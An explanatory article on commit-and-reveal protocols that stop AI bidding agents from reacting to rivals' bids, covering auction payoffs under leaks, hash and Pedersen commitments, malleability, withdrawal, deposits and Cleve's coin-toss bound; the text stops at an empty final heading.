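# Commit-and-reveal protocols that stop AI agents reacting to each other's bids

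## What an agent gains by seeing another's bid first

In a commit-and-reveal protocol, each party publishes a sealed form of its choice, and the parties open the seals only after the last one is in, so no party can read the others' choices before fixing its own. The procedure has a new use among AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that act for a person or a firm. These agents have begun to bid and negotiate with one another, and an agent that sees a rival's offer before making its own can often profit from knowing it.

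Conditioning here means choosing one's own bid or demand based on what one has learned about another agent's. An agent may learn a rival's bid by reading it, getting it from an insider, or inferring it from what the rival unintentionally reveals.

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid under the first-price rule, or the second-highest bid under the second-price rule. In an open ascending auction, by contrast, the rules allow bidders to react to one another's bids, and they routinely do. Bargaining can also use sealed offers. In bargaining by simultaneous demands, two agents who must divide 100 each name the share they want. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing.

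The protocols aim to let each bid depend on the bidder's own information and the public rules, but not on another agent's current bid. The bidder's own information includes what the item is worth to it, the results of past auctions, and a general idea of how rivals tend to bid. A protocol meets this goal if changing only a rival's current bid would leave the agent's bid the same.

### A last look in a first-price auction

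In a simple example, two bidders compete for one item. Each bidder privately knows its own value for the item, which is the most it would be willing to pay. The two values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A bidder's profit is its value minus the price if it wins and zero if it loses, and each bidder tries to maximize its expected profit.

Start with sealed bids, and suppose the other bidder bids half its value. A bid of b then wins whenever the other's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. A bidder with value v expects a profit of

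(v − b) × 2b.

The factors v − b and b add up to v, so their product is largest when they are equal, at b = v/2. Bidding half its value is therefore a bidder's best reply to a rival who does the same, and neither gains by changing its bid alone. A bidder with value v wins with probability v and gains v/2 if it wins, for an expected profit of v²/2. Since v² averages 1/3, each bidder's expected profit before it knows its value is 1/6. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and the seller collects half of it, for an expected revenue of 1/3.

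Now let one bidder move late, with the early bid in front of it. An agent that can still bid after seeing or inferring the other bids has what traders call a last look. Fischer, Güth and colleagues, in *Auctions with Leaks About Early Bids*, work out this case, with ties going to the late bidder. The late bidder's best reply is easy: match the early bid if its own value is at least that high, and otherwise let the item go. The early bidder can foresee this. A bid of b no longer beats every rival with a value below 2b, only those with a value below b, so the expected profit is now

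(v − b) × b.

The early bidder's chance of winning halves at every possible bid. This halves the expected profit from each bid but doesn't change which bid is most profitable, so the early bidder still bids v/2.

The early bidder now wins with probability v/2 and gains v/2 when it does, so its expected gain is v²/4, or 1/12 averaged over v. The seller receives the early bid whoever wins, because a late winner pays exactly that amount, and v/2 averages 1/4. Let w be the late bidder's value. The early bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2. If w is above 1/2, the late bidder always wins and pays 1/4 on average, for an expected gain of w − 1/4. If w is below 1/2, it wins with probability 2w and pays w/2 on average when it wins, for an expected gain of w². Averaged over all values of w, the upper half contributes 1/4 and the lower half 1/24, for a total of 7/24.

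The last look also sometimes gives the item to the bidder who values it less. This happens when the late bidder's value w lies between v/2 and v. For a given v, that interval has length v/2, which averages 1/4.

| Expected result | Sealed bids | Late bidder sees the early bid |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Early bidder | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Late bidder | 1/6 | 7/24 |
| Total | 2/3 | 5/8 |
| Chance that the lower-value bidder wins | 0 | 1/4 |

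The seller and the early bidder together lose 1/6, while the late bidder gains only 1/8. The difference of 1/24 is the value lost when the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

If the early bid leaks only with probability p, each of these gains and losses is multiplied by p. Fischer and colleagues tested this with students in Jena, who drew values between 20 and 120 and knew the chance of a leak. As that chance rose from zero to three quarters, late bidders' average profit rose from 13.13 to 20.59, early bidders' profit fell from 12.28 to 8.95, and the seller's revenue fell from 58.71 to 52.67. Early bidders did not systematically change their bids. Late bidders who saw a bid they could beat at a profit won in 619 of 633 cases. Leaks also happen in real auctions. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate by Ivanov and Nesterov that leaks occurred in 16% of more than 600,000 Russian procurement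 auctions.

How an honest bidder should respond to a possible leak depends on how bidders' values are distributed. *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Porter and Shoham, 2004) considers auctions in which each of N bidders peeks with some known probability. If values are evenly spread, an honest bidder should still bid (N − 1)/N of its value, however likely peeking is. The paper also finds distributions under which the risk of peeking should make an honest bidder bid more, and others under which it should bid less. In the two-bidder example, the early bidder has no better bid available, so only a change in who sees what, and when, can restore its lost profit.

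The seller loses 1/12 when bids leak, but it may still choose to leak them. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel, 2026) shows that its choice depends on how many bidders are fast enough to use a leak. With one fast bidder, the seller keeps the early bids secret, because an informed bidder pays exactly the highest early bid, while an uninformed one may pay more. With two or more, the fast bidders compete with each other and the highest early bid sets a minimum price, so a seller already holding the early bids does better by sharing it. Slow bidders can anticipate this, and the seller ends up with less than if nobody had expected a leak. For a broad class of value distributions, a seller able to bind itself in advance could do no better than to promise secrecy, which gives it a reason to want a seal it cannot break.

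### Why second-price auctions still need secrecy

In a second-price auction, an agent gains nothing by seeing the other bids first. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so an agent's own bid affects only whether it wins. Bidding above its value can only add wins at a loss, and bidding below its value can only remove wins at a profit. Its best bid is therefore exactly its value, whatever the others bid. For example, an agent with a value of 0.6 wants to beat a rival bid of 0.5 and lose to a rival bid of 0.7. Bidding 0.6 produces the right result in both cases, and the agent pays 0.5 when it wins.

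In a second-price auction, a late bidder can still use a leaked bid to raise the winner's price, because the losing bid sets it. A late bidder who values the item at 0.6 and sees a bid of 0.7 can bid 0.69, still lose, and make the winner pay 0.09 more than a truthful bid would have. In the second-price sessions at Jena, about a quarter of the bids from informed bidders who could not profitably win were just below the rival's bid. About a fifth were truthful, and 16% were close to zero, which let the winner pay almost nothing. Across all the second-price auctions, leaks made no consistent difference to revenue or profit. But if the early bidder is certain that its bid will leak and that a rival who cannot profitably win will bid just below it, its best bid falls to half its value, and every figure in the right-hand column of the table applies again.

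The larger danger is a seller who sees the bids first. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) gives the example of two bidders with values of 5 and 10. An honest second-price auction charges the winner 5. A seller who can see both bids can charge 9, and the winner cannot tell, because an honest auction would also charge 9 if the other bidder had bid 9. The seller can also enter the 9 under a false name as a shill bid, a fake bid entered by or for the auctioneer to raise the price. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) reproduces the admission of a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting mail-in customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

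Even an honest seller can lose revenue if bidders suspect it of cheating. Porter and Shoham calculate how bidders should bid when they know the probability that the seller cheats in this way. With two bidders, evenly spread values and a probability of one half, each bids two thirds of its value, and an honest seller loses a third of its revenue. If bidders are certain that the seller cheats, they bid half their value, and the second-price auction in effect becomes a first-price one.

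### What changes when the bidders are programs

Sealed bids leaked long before software agents existed, but agents can use a leak more easily than people can. A person who learns a rival's bid a minute before the deadline may not manage to act on it, while an agent can respond in seconds and check a channel for new messages all day. Agents also work through message systems that deliver events one after another. For example, Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard Google announced in 2025 for agents that delegate tasks to one another and negotiate, offers low-latency streamed updates and push notifications. On a system like that, bids that the rules call simultaneous arrive in some order, and an agent that waits can read the earlier ones before submitting its own.

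*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that A2A, which more than 150 organisations have adopted, specifies how messages travel but leaves open whether a negotiation resists manipulation. It therefore does not stop an agent from exploiting a rival's bid that it sees first. A second-price auction, which makes truthful bidding optimal, may not remove the problem either. In the paper's test of such an auction, with 30 trials per model, one language model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close. An agent that does not bid truthfully to begin with may well react to a rival's bid if it sees one, but the test did not measure that.

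Automated bidders already compete for a last look at rivals' bids when it is profitable. Mazorra and colleagues study builders, specialised firms that assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and use software to bid for the right to have their block used. Their bids go through intermediaries that continuously update the competing offers, and a builder with a faster connection can respond to a rival's bid when slower builders no longer can. Mazorra and colleagues prove that if the seller shows the highest early bid to all the fast bidders, each fast bidder wins more often and earns more than any slow one.

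### The message board, the adversary and three questions

Much of a seller's ability to cheat comes from talking to each bidder separately. In Ferreira and Weinberg's model, a bidder has a private channel to the seller and learns only whether it won and what it pays, so the seller can present a different auction to each bidder. Hiding the losing bids from the seller does not solve this. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) shows that if a deterministic second-price protocol with private communication hides from the seller how far the losing values lie below the price, the seller can manipulate the winner's payment without any bidder detecting it. In *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), by contrast, any buyer can send a message to all participants at once.

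The protocols that follow assume a shared message board. Any participant can post to it, nobody can alter or remove a post, and every reader sees the same posts in the same order. Real networks only approximate this, and the order of messages in them is a separate problem. The board stops a seller from telling two bidders different things. But if the bids on it are readable, agents can easily base their own bids on them, so bidders have to post commitments, which are short strings that fix a bid without revealing it.

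The safest design assumes an adversary who controls some of the bidders, and perhaps the seller as well. The adversary knows everything its bidders know, reads each post as soon as it appears, and decides what its bidders post and when. It may also invent bidders. Ferreira and Weinberg see no hope of preventing an online auctioneer from creating thousands of fake bidders if it could raise its revenue that way undetected.

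Can this adversary read an honest bid early? If so, the right-hand column of the table is roughly what the honest bidder can expect.

An agent that can withhold its own bid after sealing it can regain most of the advantage of seeing the other bids first. An adversary controlling ten bidders could seal ten different bids, wait for the honest bidders to open theirs, and then open only its lowest winning bid. This works even if no honest bid leaks before the deadline.

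An agent that controls the end of an auction can gain by bidding later than everyone else. In an example from *Leaderless Auctions*, a research post by the investment firm Paradigm, Alice bids $10,000 for one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. Bob, who controls the final stage of the auction, has a few more seconds to act. The market price jumps to $11,000 in that time, so Bob bids $10,001 and makes $999. Sealing Alice's bid would only partly help her, because Bob would still have seen the jump before bidding and she would not. Paradigm therefore aims for auctions with "no latecomers", meaning that nobody can construct a bid after the deadline, and "no free option", meaning that anyone who keeps the power to cancel a bid has to pay for it in advance.

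## Committing to a bid with a hash and revealing it later

When an adversary reads every post as soon as it appears, an honest agent's first post has to commit the agent to its bid without revealing anything about it. A hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, can do both. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one digit of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the original.

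### The messages in order

Suppose two bidders, Alice and Bob, each use an agent to bid on the item in auction 17. Bids are whole dollar amounts below $100,000, and H is the hash function.

1. The seller posts the auction number, the pricing and tie rules, the times at which the commit phase and the reveal phase end, and the exact format for the input to the hash.
2. Alice chooses her bid, b = 41,000, and draws a nonce r, a random number 128 bits long.
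3. She computes c = H(Alice, 17, 41000, r), signs c with her own key and posts it. The string c is her commitment. She keeps b and r to herself. Bob does the same with a bid of 38,500 and a nonce of his own.
4. The commit phase ends, and no later commitment counts.
5. In the reveal phase, Alice posts b and r, which together are her opening. Bob posts his.
6. Every reader recomputes both hashes from the posted values and compares them with the commitments on the board. A bid counts only if its hash matches.
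7. Every reader applies the pricing rule. Alice wins, and pays 41,000 under the first-price rule or 38,500 under the second-price rule.

Ferreira and Weinberg analyse the same two rounds with the seller forwarding all the messages. With a shared board, the seller doesn't forward messages. It also can't charge Alice 40,999 in the second-price auction by claiming that somebody bid that much, because that bid would need a matching commitment made before the close.

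### Hiding and binding

A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the bid from it before it is opened. It is binding if the committer cannot open it to a different bid.

The commitment is binding because the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs. But nobody has published one for SHA-256, and a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ hashes, or roughly 10¹⁹ years on a machine that computes a trillion hashes a second.

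The input format also matters. If bidders wrote the nonce directly after the bid, a bid of 950 with a nonce beginning 0471 and a bid of 9500 with a nonce beginning 471 could give the same string of digits. A bidder could then open one commitment as either bid without breaking the hash function. Giving every field a fixed length prevents this.

A hash function that is hard to invert may still leak part of its input, such as the first digits of the bid. Cryptographers therefore usually prove hiding in the random oracle model, an idealisation in which the hash function returns a fresh random output for every new input. In that model, c is useful only to someone who already has the exact input to test, including the nonce.

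*A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* (2022) uses such a commitment in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Each input consists of a one-time address, a price and a random number, each 256 bits long, and SHA-256 reduces these 768 bits to 256. The paper also gives formulas for when a hash commitment would withstand an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a 768-bit input, this requires an output of only 48 bits for hiding and 1,536 bits for binding. A 48-bit output would not bind bidders in practice, because a bidder could find a collision after about 17 million tries. SHA-256's 256-bit output meets neither requirement, so both its hiding and its binding rely on opponents having limited computing power.

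### Guessing a bid that has no nonce

Suppose Alice leaves out the nonce and posts H(Alice, 17, b). Bob knows her name, the auction number and the range of allowed bids, so he can hash each possible bid from 0 to 99,999 until one matches her commitment. At a million hashes a second, this takes at most a tenth of a second, so he learns her bid long before the commit phase ends. The attack works even if the hash function is secure, because the function hides only inputs that are hard to guess, and there are only 100,000 possible bids.

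With a nonce, Bob has to guess the bid and the nonce together. A 32-bit nonce has about 4.3 billion possible values, so there are 4.3 × 10¹⁴ combinations of bid and nonce. The trillion-hash machine can try them all in about seven minutes. A 128-bit nonce raises the number of combinations to 3.4 × 10⁴³, and the same machine would need about 10²⁴ years.

This protection works only if the nonce is unpredictable, and a number made up by a language model may not be. The nonce must also be new for each auction. If Alice reuses r in auction 18, everyone who read her opening in auction 17 knows it and can find her new bid within 100,000 guesses. She must also store r until the reveal phase, because she can't open her bid without it.

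### Pedersen commitments

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, describes a commitment that no amount of computing can open early. It uses arithmetic with remainders. Everyone shares a large prime p, another prime q that divides p − 1, and two numbers g and h whose powers, as remainders after division by p, run through the same q values. Some exponent x turns g into h, so that gˣ = h, and the scheme needs an h for which nobody knows x. Finding x from g and h is the discrete logarithm problem. To commit to b, a bidder draws a random r between 0 and q − 1 and publishes

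c = gᵇ hʳ (mod p).

In a toy example with p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3, Alice bids 4 with nonce 7. Modulo 23, 2⁴ is 16 and 3⁷ is 2. Their product is 32, which reduces to 9, so Alice posts 9.

Bob learns nothing about Alice's bid from the number 9. The same number is also a commitment to a bid of 1 with nonce 6, since 2 × 16 is 32 again. For every bid from 0 to 10, exactly one nonce leads to 9. Alice drew her nonce at random, so seeing 9 doesn't make any bid more likely than it was before, however much computing power Bob has.

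Binding is weaker. If Alice could find the 6, she could open her commitment as a bid of 1. But Pedersen proves that two openings (b, r) and (b′, r′) of the same commitment reveal the secret exponent:

x = (b − b′) / (r′ − r) (mod q).

In the toy version this is 3 divided by −1, which is −3, or 8 modulo 11. 2⁸ = 256 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 23, which is h. A bidder who can change its bid can therefore solve the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can do that by trial and error when p = 23, but no known method works in useful time on existing computers when p is hundreds of digits long.

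It therefore matters who chooses h. Anyone who makes h by raising g to a power x of their choice can open any of their commitments as any bid. A seller who did this could enter shill bids and set their values after reading the honest bids. Pedersen suggests that a trusted party or a joint coin-flipping procedure should choose g and h. Ferreira and Weinberg have each bidder publish its own h, which the others use for the commitments they send to that bidder. This adds one preparatory round, which can serve any number of later auctions.

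| | SHA-256 with a 128-bit nonce | Pedersen |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding against real computers | Holds if the hash behaves like a random function | Holds |
| Hiding against unlimited computing power | Fails: a search finds the only bid that fits | Holds |
| Binding against real computers | Holds while nobody can find a collision | Holds while nobody can find x |
| Binding against unlimited computing power | Fails: a search finds a collision | Fails: a search finds x |
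| Preparation | None | A g and h for which nobody knows x |

No commitment can be secure against both a reader and a committer with unlimited computing power. If only one bid fits the published string, the reader can find it by trying every possibility. If two bids fit, the committer can find openings for both and choose which to reveal. Di Crescenzo, Katz and colleagues, in *Efficient and Non-Interactive Non-Malleable Commitment*, observe that the choice of protection depends on the use, and that perfect hiding, which protects against such a reader, is valuable when some commitments are never opened.

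In the auction above, every bidder publishes its bid within hours or minutes, so permanent hiding gains little. Binding has to last only until the auction settles, since finding a discrete logarithm a year later wouldn't change the result. A salted hash (one with a nonce mixed in) is enough and needs less computation, which is why *A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* prefers it to Pedersen's scheme. Pedersen commitments are more useful when losing bids should stay secret, or when bidders have to prove something about bids they haven't opened. For example, two commitments to the same bid differ only by a power of h, so their owner can prove the bids are equal by publishing the difference between the nonces.

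### Copying a bid without reading it

Hiding and binding do not stop Bob from basing his bid on Alice's. Suppose the protocol used commitments that left out the bidder's name, c = H(b, r). Bob could copy Alice's c from the board and post it as his own commitment without knowing her bid. When Alice posts b and r, he posts them too, and his opening is valid.

*Mutually Independent Commitments*, by Liskov, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, gives an example from bargaining. Alice is selling something to Bob and commits to the lowest price she would take. Bob copies her commitment and submits it as his commitment to the highest price he would pay. This forces her to sell at her minimum, even though Bob didn't know it in advance.

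If Bob wins ties in a first-price auction, copying gives him the same 7/24 as the late bidder in the two-bidder example, as long as he can stay silent when Alice's bid turns out to be above his value.

A rule against identical strings would block an exact copy of a commitment, and a rule that the earlier commitment wins ties would make copying pointless. Neither rule helps with Pedersen commitments. *Mutually Independent Commitment*, a shorter 2001 memo by the same group, shows how to disguise the copy. Bob picks a random number s and multiplies Alice's commitment by hˢ. This gives a commitment to the same bid with nonce r + s, and it looks like any other random number on the board.

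Bob can also outbid her. He multiplies by g as well:

c × g × hˢ = gᵇ hʳ × g × hˢ = gᵇ⁺¹ hʳ⁺ˢ.

This is a commitment to b + 1. In the toy version, Alice has posted 9. Bob chooses s = 3, and 3³ = 27 leaves remainder 4. He computes 9 × 2 × 4 = 72, which leaves remainder 3, and posts 3. Alice opens with bid 4 and nonce 7. Bob adds 1 to her bid and 3 to her nonce, and opens with bid 5 and nonce 10. His opening passes the check because 2⁵ × 3¹⁰ leaves remainder 3. Bob wins by the smallest possible margin, although he didn't know his own bid when he committed to it.

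A seller can use the same trick to raise the price. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* describes an auctioneer who turns a commitment to b into a commitment to b − 1 and enters it as a shill bid. In the second-price example with values of 5 and 10, this raises the price from 5 to 9, as if the seller had read the bids.

One simple defence is to control the order of the openings. In the 2001 memo, Alice commits before Bob and Bob opens before Alice. Bob must open before he sees her nonce, so he can't open a commitment he copied from her. With many bidders, they open one at a time in the reverse of the order they committed, which takes as many steps as there are bidders. The last bidder to open also sees every other bid before deciding whether to open at all.

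### Names inside the seal, and non-malleable commitments

The hash protocol has a simpler defence, because c = H(identity, auction number, b, r) includes the bidder's identity. If Bob reposts Alice's commitment, readers will check his opening by computing the hash with his name in the first field, and the result won't match because Alice used her own name. Creating false identities doesn't help Bob either, because he would need to post as Alice, and the board accepts posts under her name only if they carry her signature. The auction number prevents somebody from reposting Alice's old signed commitment in a new auction, where she would appear to have bid.

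Putting the bidder's name inside a Pedersen commitment does not have the same effect, because the arithmetic that shifts the bid can shift the name as well. Suppose bidders commit to a single number, equal to their bidder number times 100,000 plus their bid, and Alice is number 1 and Bob is number 2. Alice's bid of 41,000 becomes 141,000. Bob multiplies her commitment by g to the power 100,001, which changes the contents to 241,001, a valid bid of 41,001 in Bob's name. Ferreira and Weinberg have bidders sign their bids before committing to them, since adding a constant to Alice's signed bid does not produce a bid signed by Bob.

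Cryptographers call a commitment malleable if somebody can turn it into a commitment to a related value without knowing what it contains. Dolev, Dwork and Naor introduced non-malleability in *Non-Malleable Cryptography* in 1991, with bidding for contracts among the intended uses. Roughly, a commitment scheme is non-malleable if seeing Alice's commitment doesn't improve Bob's chance of committing to a related bid. If all 100,000 bids are equally likely, a bidder who hasn't seen Alice's commitment has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of bidding exactly one dollar more than she does. Bob can do it with certainty by multiplying her commitment by g, so Pedersen's scheme is malleable.

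Dwork and Naor point out in *Non-Malleability* that making Bob prove he knows what is in his commitment does not by itself solve the problem, because the proof may be malleable too. Bob could alter Alice's proof and present it as his own.

Di Crescenzo and colleagues build a scheme that resists this kind of tampering with only one message from each bidder. The message contains a commitment to a secret one-time key, a commitment to the bid, and a tag, which is a checksum of the sealed bid that only somebody with the key can compute. The bid commitment is made with public numbers that depend on the key commitment. If Bob keeps Alice's key commitment and alters the sealed bid, he can't compute the right tag. If he substitutes his own key commitment, he has to use different public numbers, and Alice's opening no longer helps him open his bid. The scheme needs a trusted party to set up its public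 parameters, whereas Dolev and colleagues' original construction needs no trusted party but takes many rounds of messages.

Even a non-malleable commitment still needs to include the bidder's name. Liskov and colleagues explain that the original definition of non-malleability allows exact copying because it covers cases where Alice and the person receiving Bob's message don't know about each other, and Bob can always relay what he hears. Di Crescenzo and colleagues add that the original protocol also lets an adversary make a different-looking commitment to the same value unless the users have identities.

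The definitions also differ on when the protection applies. Some schemes guarantee only that Bob can't open a related bid, though he may be able to post one he doesn't know how to open. That is harmless if only Bob can open his commitment, but not if the protocol lets other people force commitments open by computation, since they would then open the related bid for him.

If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, hash commitments mostly prevent an agent from turning a rival's commitment into one for a related bid, because the outputs for b and b + 1 are unrelated. SHA-256 differs from a random oracle in one known way. Given the hash of a message and its length, anyone can compute the hash of that message with some padding and further text added at the end. If bids must follow a fixed format, the longer input won't fit it, and readers would reject the opening. Dwork and Naor call the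 random-oracle assumption a drastic simplification, and cryptographers disagree about how much a proof based on it is worth. Still, a salted hash in a fixed format that includes the bidder's name and the auction number is a reasonable default, while a bare Pedersen commitment is not safe for bidding.

### What an opening proves

A valid opening proves that the bidder who signed c had fixed this bid, for this auction, by the time c appeared on the board. Anyone can check the opening without trusting the seller, and can work out the winner and the price from the valid openings.

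A hash does not record when it was posted, so a matching hash does not prove that the bidder chose the bid before seeing the others. A commitment posted one second after Alice's opening passes the same check as one posted an hour before it. The protocol therefore relies on every reader agreeing that the last accepted commitment came before the first opening.

The hash also does not force bidders to open their commitments, and the formal definitions do not count a refusal to open as a related bid. Liskov and colleagues write that this is unavoidable, since a bidder may already know another's value when deciding whether to open.

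Commitments are also public. Zhu, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, notes that a bidder who sends a hash to an auction contract reveals that it wants to bid, and that anyone can count the commitments. If the bidder has to lock up money with the hash, the amount also sets an upper limit on its bid. Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues (2026), in *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains*, explain that the time of a commitment can give away a hidden bid when the item's market price is moving, and that the bidder's name suggests how much it usually pays. They also note that a rival who sees no other commitments knows it can safely bid low. They therefore want a protocol to hide whether a bid exists and who made it, as well as its value.

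The number of commitments alone can change a bid considerably. Under the (N − 1)/N rule for first-price auctions, an agent with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.40 against one rival and 0.64 against four. An agent that waits until just before the close can count the commitments and choose its bid accordingly, while one that commits early has to guess. A seller can exploit this by posting three commitments under false names. If the agent treats each commitment as a real rival, it raises its bid from 0.40 to 0.64, and the seller never has to open the three false ones.

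## Bidders and auctioneers who refuse to reveal

A hash commitment fixes a bid, but the bidder can still decline to open it. The bidder can wait until the end of the reveal phase, read everyone else's openings, and then choose whichever option is more profitable.

A bidder that can refuse to reveal can commit to several bids under different names and open only the lowest one that wins. For example, a bidder in a first-price auction commits to 50 under one name and 100 under another. In the reveal phase, the best rival opens a bid of 40. The bidder opens the 50, never opens the 100, and wins. It pays 50 instead of the 100 it would have paid with a single commitment to 100. If the rival had opened 70, the bidder would have opened the 100 and still won. With a hundred names, committed to every whole number from 1 to 100, it would have opened the 41 against the rival's 40.

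Selective reveal, opening a commitment only if the other openings make that profitable, works like a financial option. The commitment to 100 gave the bidder a free right to buy at that price, with no obligation. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) points out that buyers can also profit by posing as several bidders, although people usually associate false names with sellers.

Counting an unopened bid as no bid keeps the auction running, but it also lets a bidder withdraw by refusing to reveal. An auctioneer could try to prevent this by cancelling the auction whenever a commitment is left unopened. As Ferreira and Weinberg observe, anyone could then stop an auction by committing and disappearing, and a restarted auction would begin with some of the honest bids already public.

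Alpos and colleagues call the missing protection "No Free Bid Withdrawal". They compare a run in which all bidders open their commitments with one in which an adversary may withhold some. The property requires that if the winning bid is lower in the second run, whoever withheld the higher bid pays something.

### How large a deposit must be

Auctions usually charge for withdrawal by requiring a deposit with each commitment. The bidder gets the deposit back if it opens the commitment and forfeits it otherwise. In the example, hiding the bid of 100 saves the bidder 50, so each deposit has to exceed 50.

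More generally, suppose a bidder commits to a low bid and a high bid, each with a deposit d. Hiding the high bid pays whenever d is smaller than the gap between the two. Take a bidder with a value of 1 whose rival's bid falls evenly between 0 and 1/2. A single bid of 1/2 always wins and gains 1/2. Now let the bidder commit to both 1/4 and 1/2. Half the time the rival opens more than 1/4, and the bidder opens both and gains 1/2 as before. The other half of the time it opens only the 1/4 and gains 3/4 − d. The pair is therefore worth

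(1/4 − d) / 2

more than the single bid, which is a profit for any deposit below 1/4.

A bidder that commits to several bids chooses the gap between them. If it spaces ten bids 10 apart, a deposit of 11 on each is enough to deter it, because hiding a bid saves 10 and costs 11. But the bidder can respond by committing only to 50 and 100, so that hiding the 100 bid saves 50 and still costs 11. To rule out every such combination, the deposit has to be as large as the highest bid the auction allows. A deposit of that size also deters a bidder that no longer wants the item and would prefer to reveal none of its bids.

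It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit. If the winner receives it, a bidder who committed to bids of 50 and 100 can reveal only the 50, win, and get back the deposit it lost on the 100. If the seller receives it, the seller can hide its own shill bids without losing money. Destroying the deposit deters both, and *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) uses this rule for auctions with several winners.

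*ZeroAuction* (Zhang, Yeo and colleagues) describes a simple smart contract of this kind, condensed from ones in use. Every bidder sends the same deposit with its hash. In the reveal phase, the contract checks the hash and rejects any bid above the deposit. If the bid is the highest so far, the contract keeps that amount from the deposit, returns the rest and refunds the previous leader. Without the cap, a bidder could bid more than its deposit, win, refuse to pay and lose only the deposit.

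### What deposits reveal and what they cost

If a bidder's public deposit must equal its bid, the deposit reveals the bid. Letting bidders deposit extra to disguise their bids helps less than one might expect, according to *On-Chain Auctions with Deposits* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2021), which studied Namebase, a marketplace that auctioned internet domain names under the second-price rule. Everyone there could see each bidder's total deposit. Bidders deposited more than they bid in 58% of all bids. In the auction for ".scholar", the sixth bidder deposited far more than it bid, and nobody bid after that.

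In their model, a large deposit might scare off rivals because locking up money costs a bidder a fraction c of the deposit. If a later bidder can work out from the deposit that the earlier one values the item at v, it will enter only if its own value is above (1 + c)v, since to win it must pay v and lock up at least v. When high values are common and locking up money is costly enough, the model has an equilibrium in which the early bidder deposits either nothing or the maximum. A late bidder who sees the maximum stays out unless its value is very high, so the item can go to the bidder who values it less.

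The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker. In 55% of cases the winner had both over-deposited and bid last, which Schlegel and Mamageishvili read as a sign of deterrence. But more than three quarters of the domains had at most two bidders, so the winner would often have bid last without deterring anyone.

If every bidder must post the same deposit, its size reveals nothing about the bid. Schlegel and Mamageishvili find that when deposits reveal nothing, bidders bid almost truthfully and the only loss is the cost of locking up the money. Another approach is to hide the deposit amounts. *A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* describes a system called FAST, in which a committee of m members can jointly open secret deposits. FAST relies on fewer than m/2 − 2 members being corrupt.

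Equal deposits restrict agents with little capital. An agent that wants to bid 20 in an auction capped at 100 has to lock up 100. If it has 500, it can enter only five such auctions at once, with bids totaling 100. The seller has to choose the cap without knowing what bidders would pay, and may exclude poorer bidders by setting it too high or the highest bids by setting it too low.

Honest agents can also lose their deposits. Tyagi, Arun and colleagues note in *Riggs* that an unreliable connection or network congestion may prevent a bidder from opening its bid in time. Rivals have a reason to block an opening, because doing so removes a competitor. An agent that crashes or loses its nonce may also be unable to open its bid.

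Bidders can tie up less capital if a single pool of money backs several bids. Tyagi and colleagues show how a bidder could abuse a simple version of this. A bidder that regrets a bid during the reveal phase could set up a short auction, buy its own item at a high price, and so drain the pool until it no longer covers the regretted bid. The operator can prevent this by making all auctions start and end together, or by requiring each bidder to give a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that its active bids add up to no more than its pool without revealing the underlying data.

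Alpos and colleagues go further and let a bidder use one fixed deposit for any number of auctions. The bidder proves that it owns one of the registered deposits without showing which, so the deposit reveals neither the bid nor the bidder. Each deposit supports only one commitment per auction, so the bidder in the opening example would need two. But their definition requires only that a bidder lose some money by withdrawing a bid, and the loss may be smaller than the gain. An agent that refuses to reveal its bids in three auctions at once would also seem to lose its deposit only once, so the deposit would have to exceed the combined gain to deter it.

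### Why better messages cannot solve the problem

A 1986 result about coin tossing limits how far a better exchange of messages can reduce the benefit of refusing to reveal.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to agree on a random bit over a network. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces his, and Alice opens hers. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Once Bob has announced his bit, Alice knows the result but Bob doesn't. If she wants a 1 and the result is 0, she stops replying. If Bob then tosses a coin by himself, she gets her 1 three quarters of the time.

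Cleve showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that more elaborate protocols have the same weakness. In *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, Beimel, Omri and Orlov state the result for any number of parties, which is that if at least half may be malicious, the malicious parties can bias any r-round protocol by an amount of order 1/r.

The reason is easiest to see with two parties. At every point in the protocol, each party needs a fallback bit to use if the other vanishes. The two fallback bits are independent before the first message, so they agree half the time, and after the last message they always agree. The probability of agreement therefore rises by a half over the r rounds, so in some round it must rise by at least roughly 1/r. At that point one party knows more about the result than the other and can profit by stopping. It only has to follow the protocol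 and choose when to quit, without breaking any encryption. Adding rounds reduces the bias but cannot remove it.

Cleve's theorem is about coin tosses, but it also rules out a general method for fairly computing any joint result when half the parties may stop early, because such a method would let them toss a fair coin. It doesn't show that every auction rule is equally easy to manipulate. An adversary who can invent bidders can always create a majority, so an auction open to anyone needs something besides messages, such as money at stake, a separate group with an honest majority, or a way to open a bid after its owner goes silent.

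### Auctioneers and credible auctions

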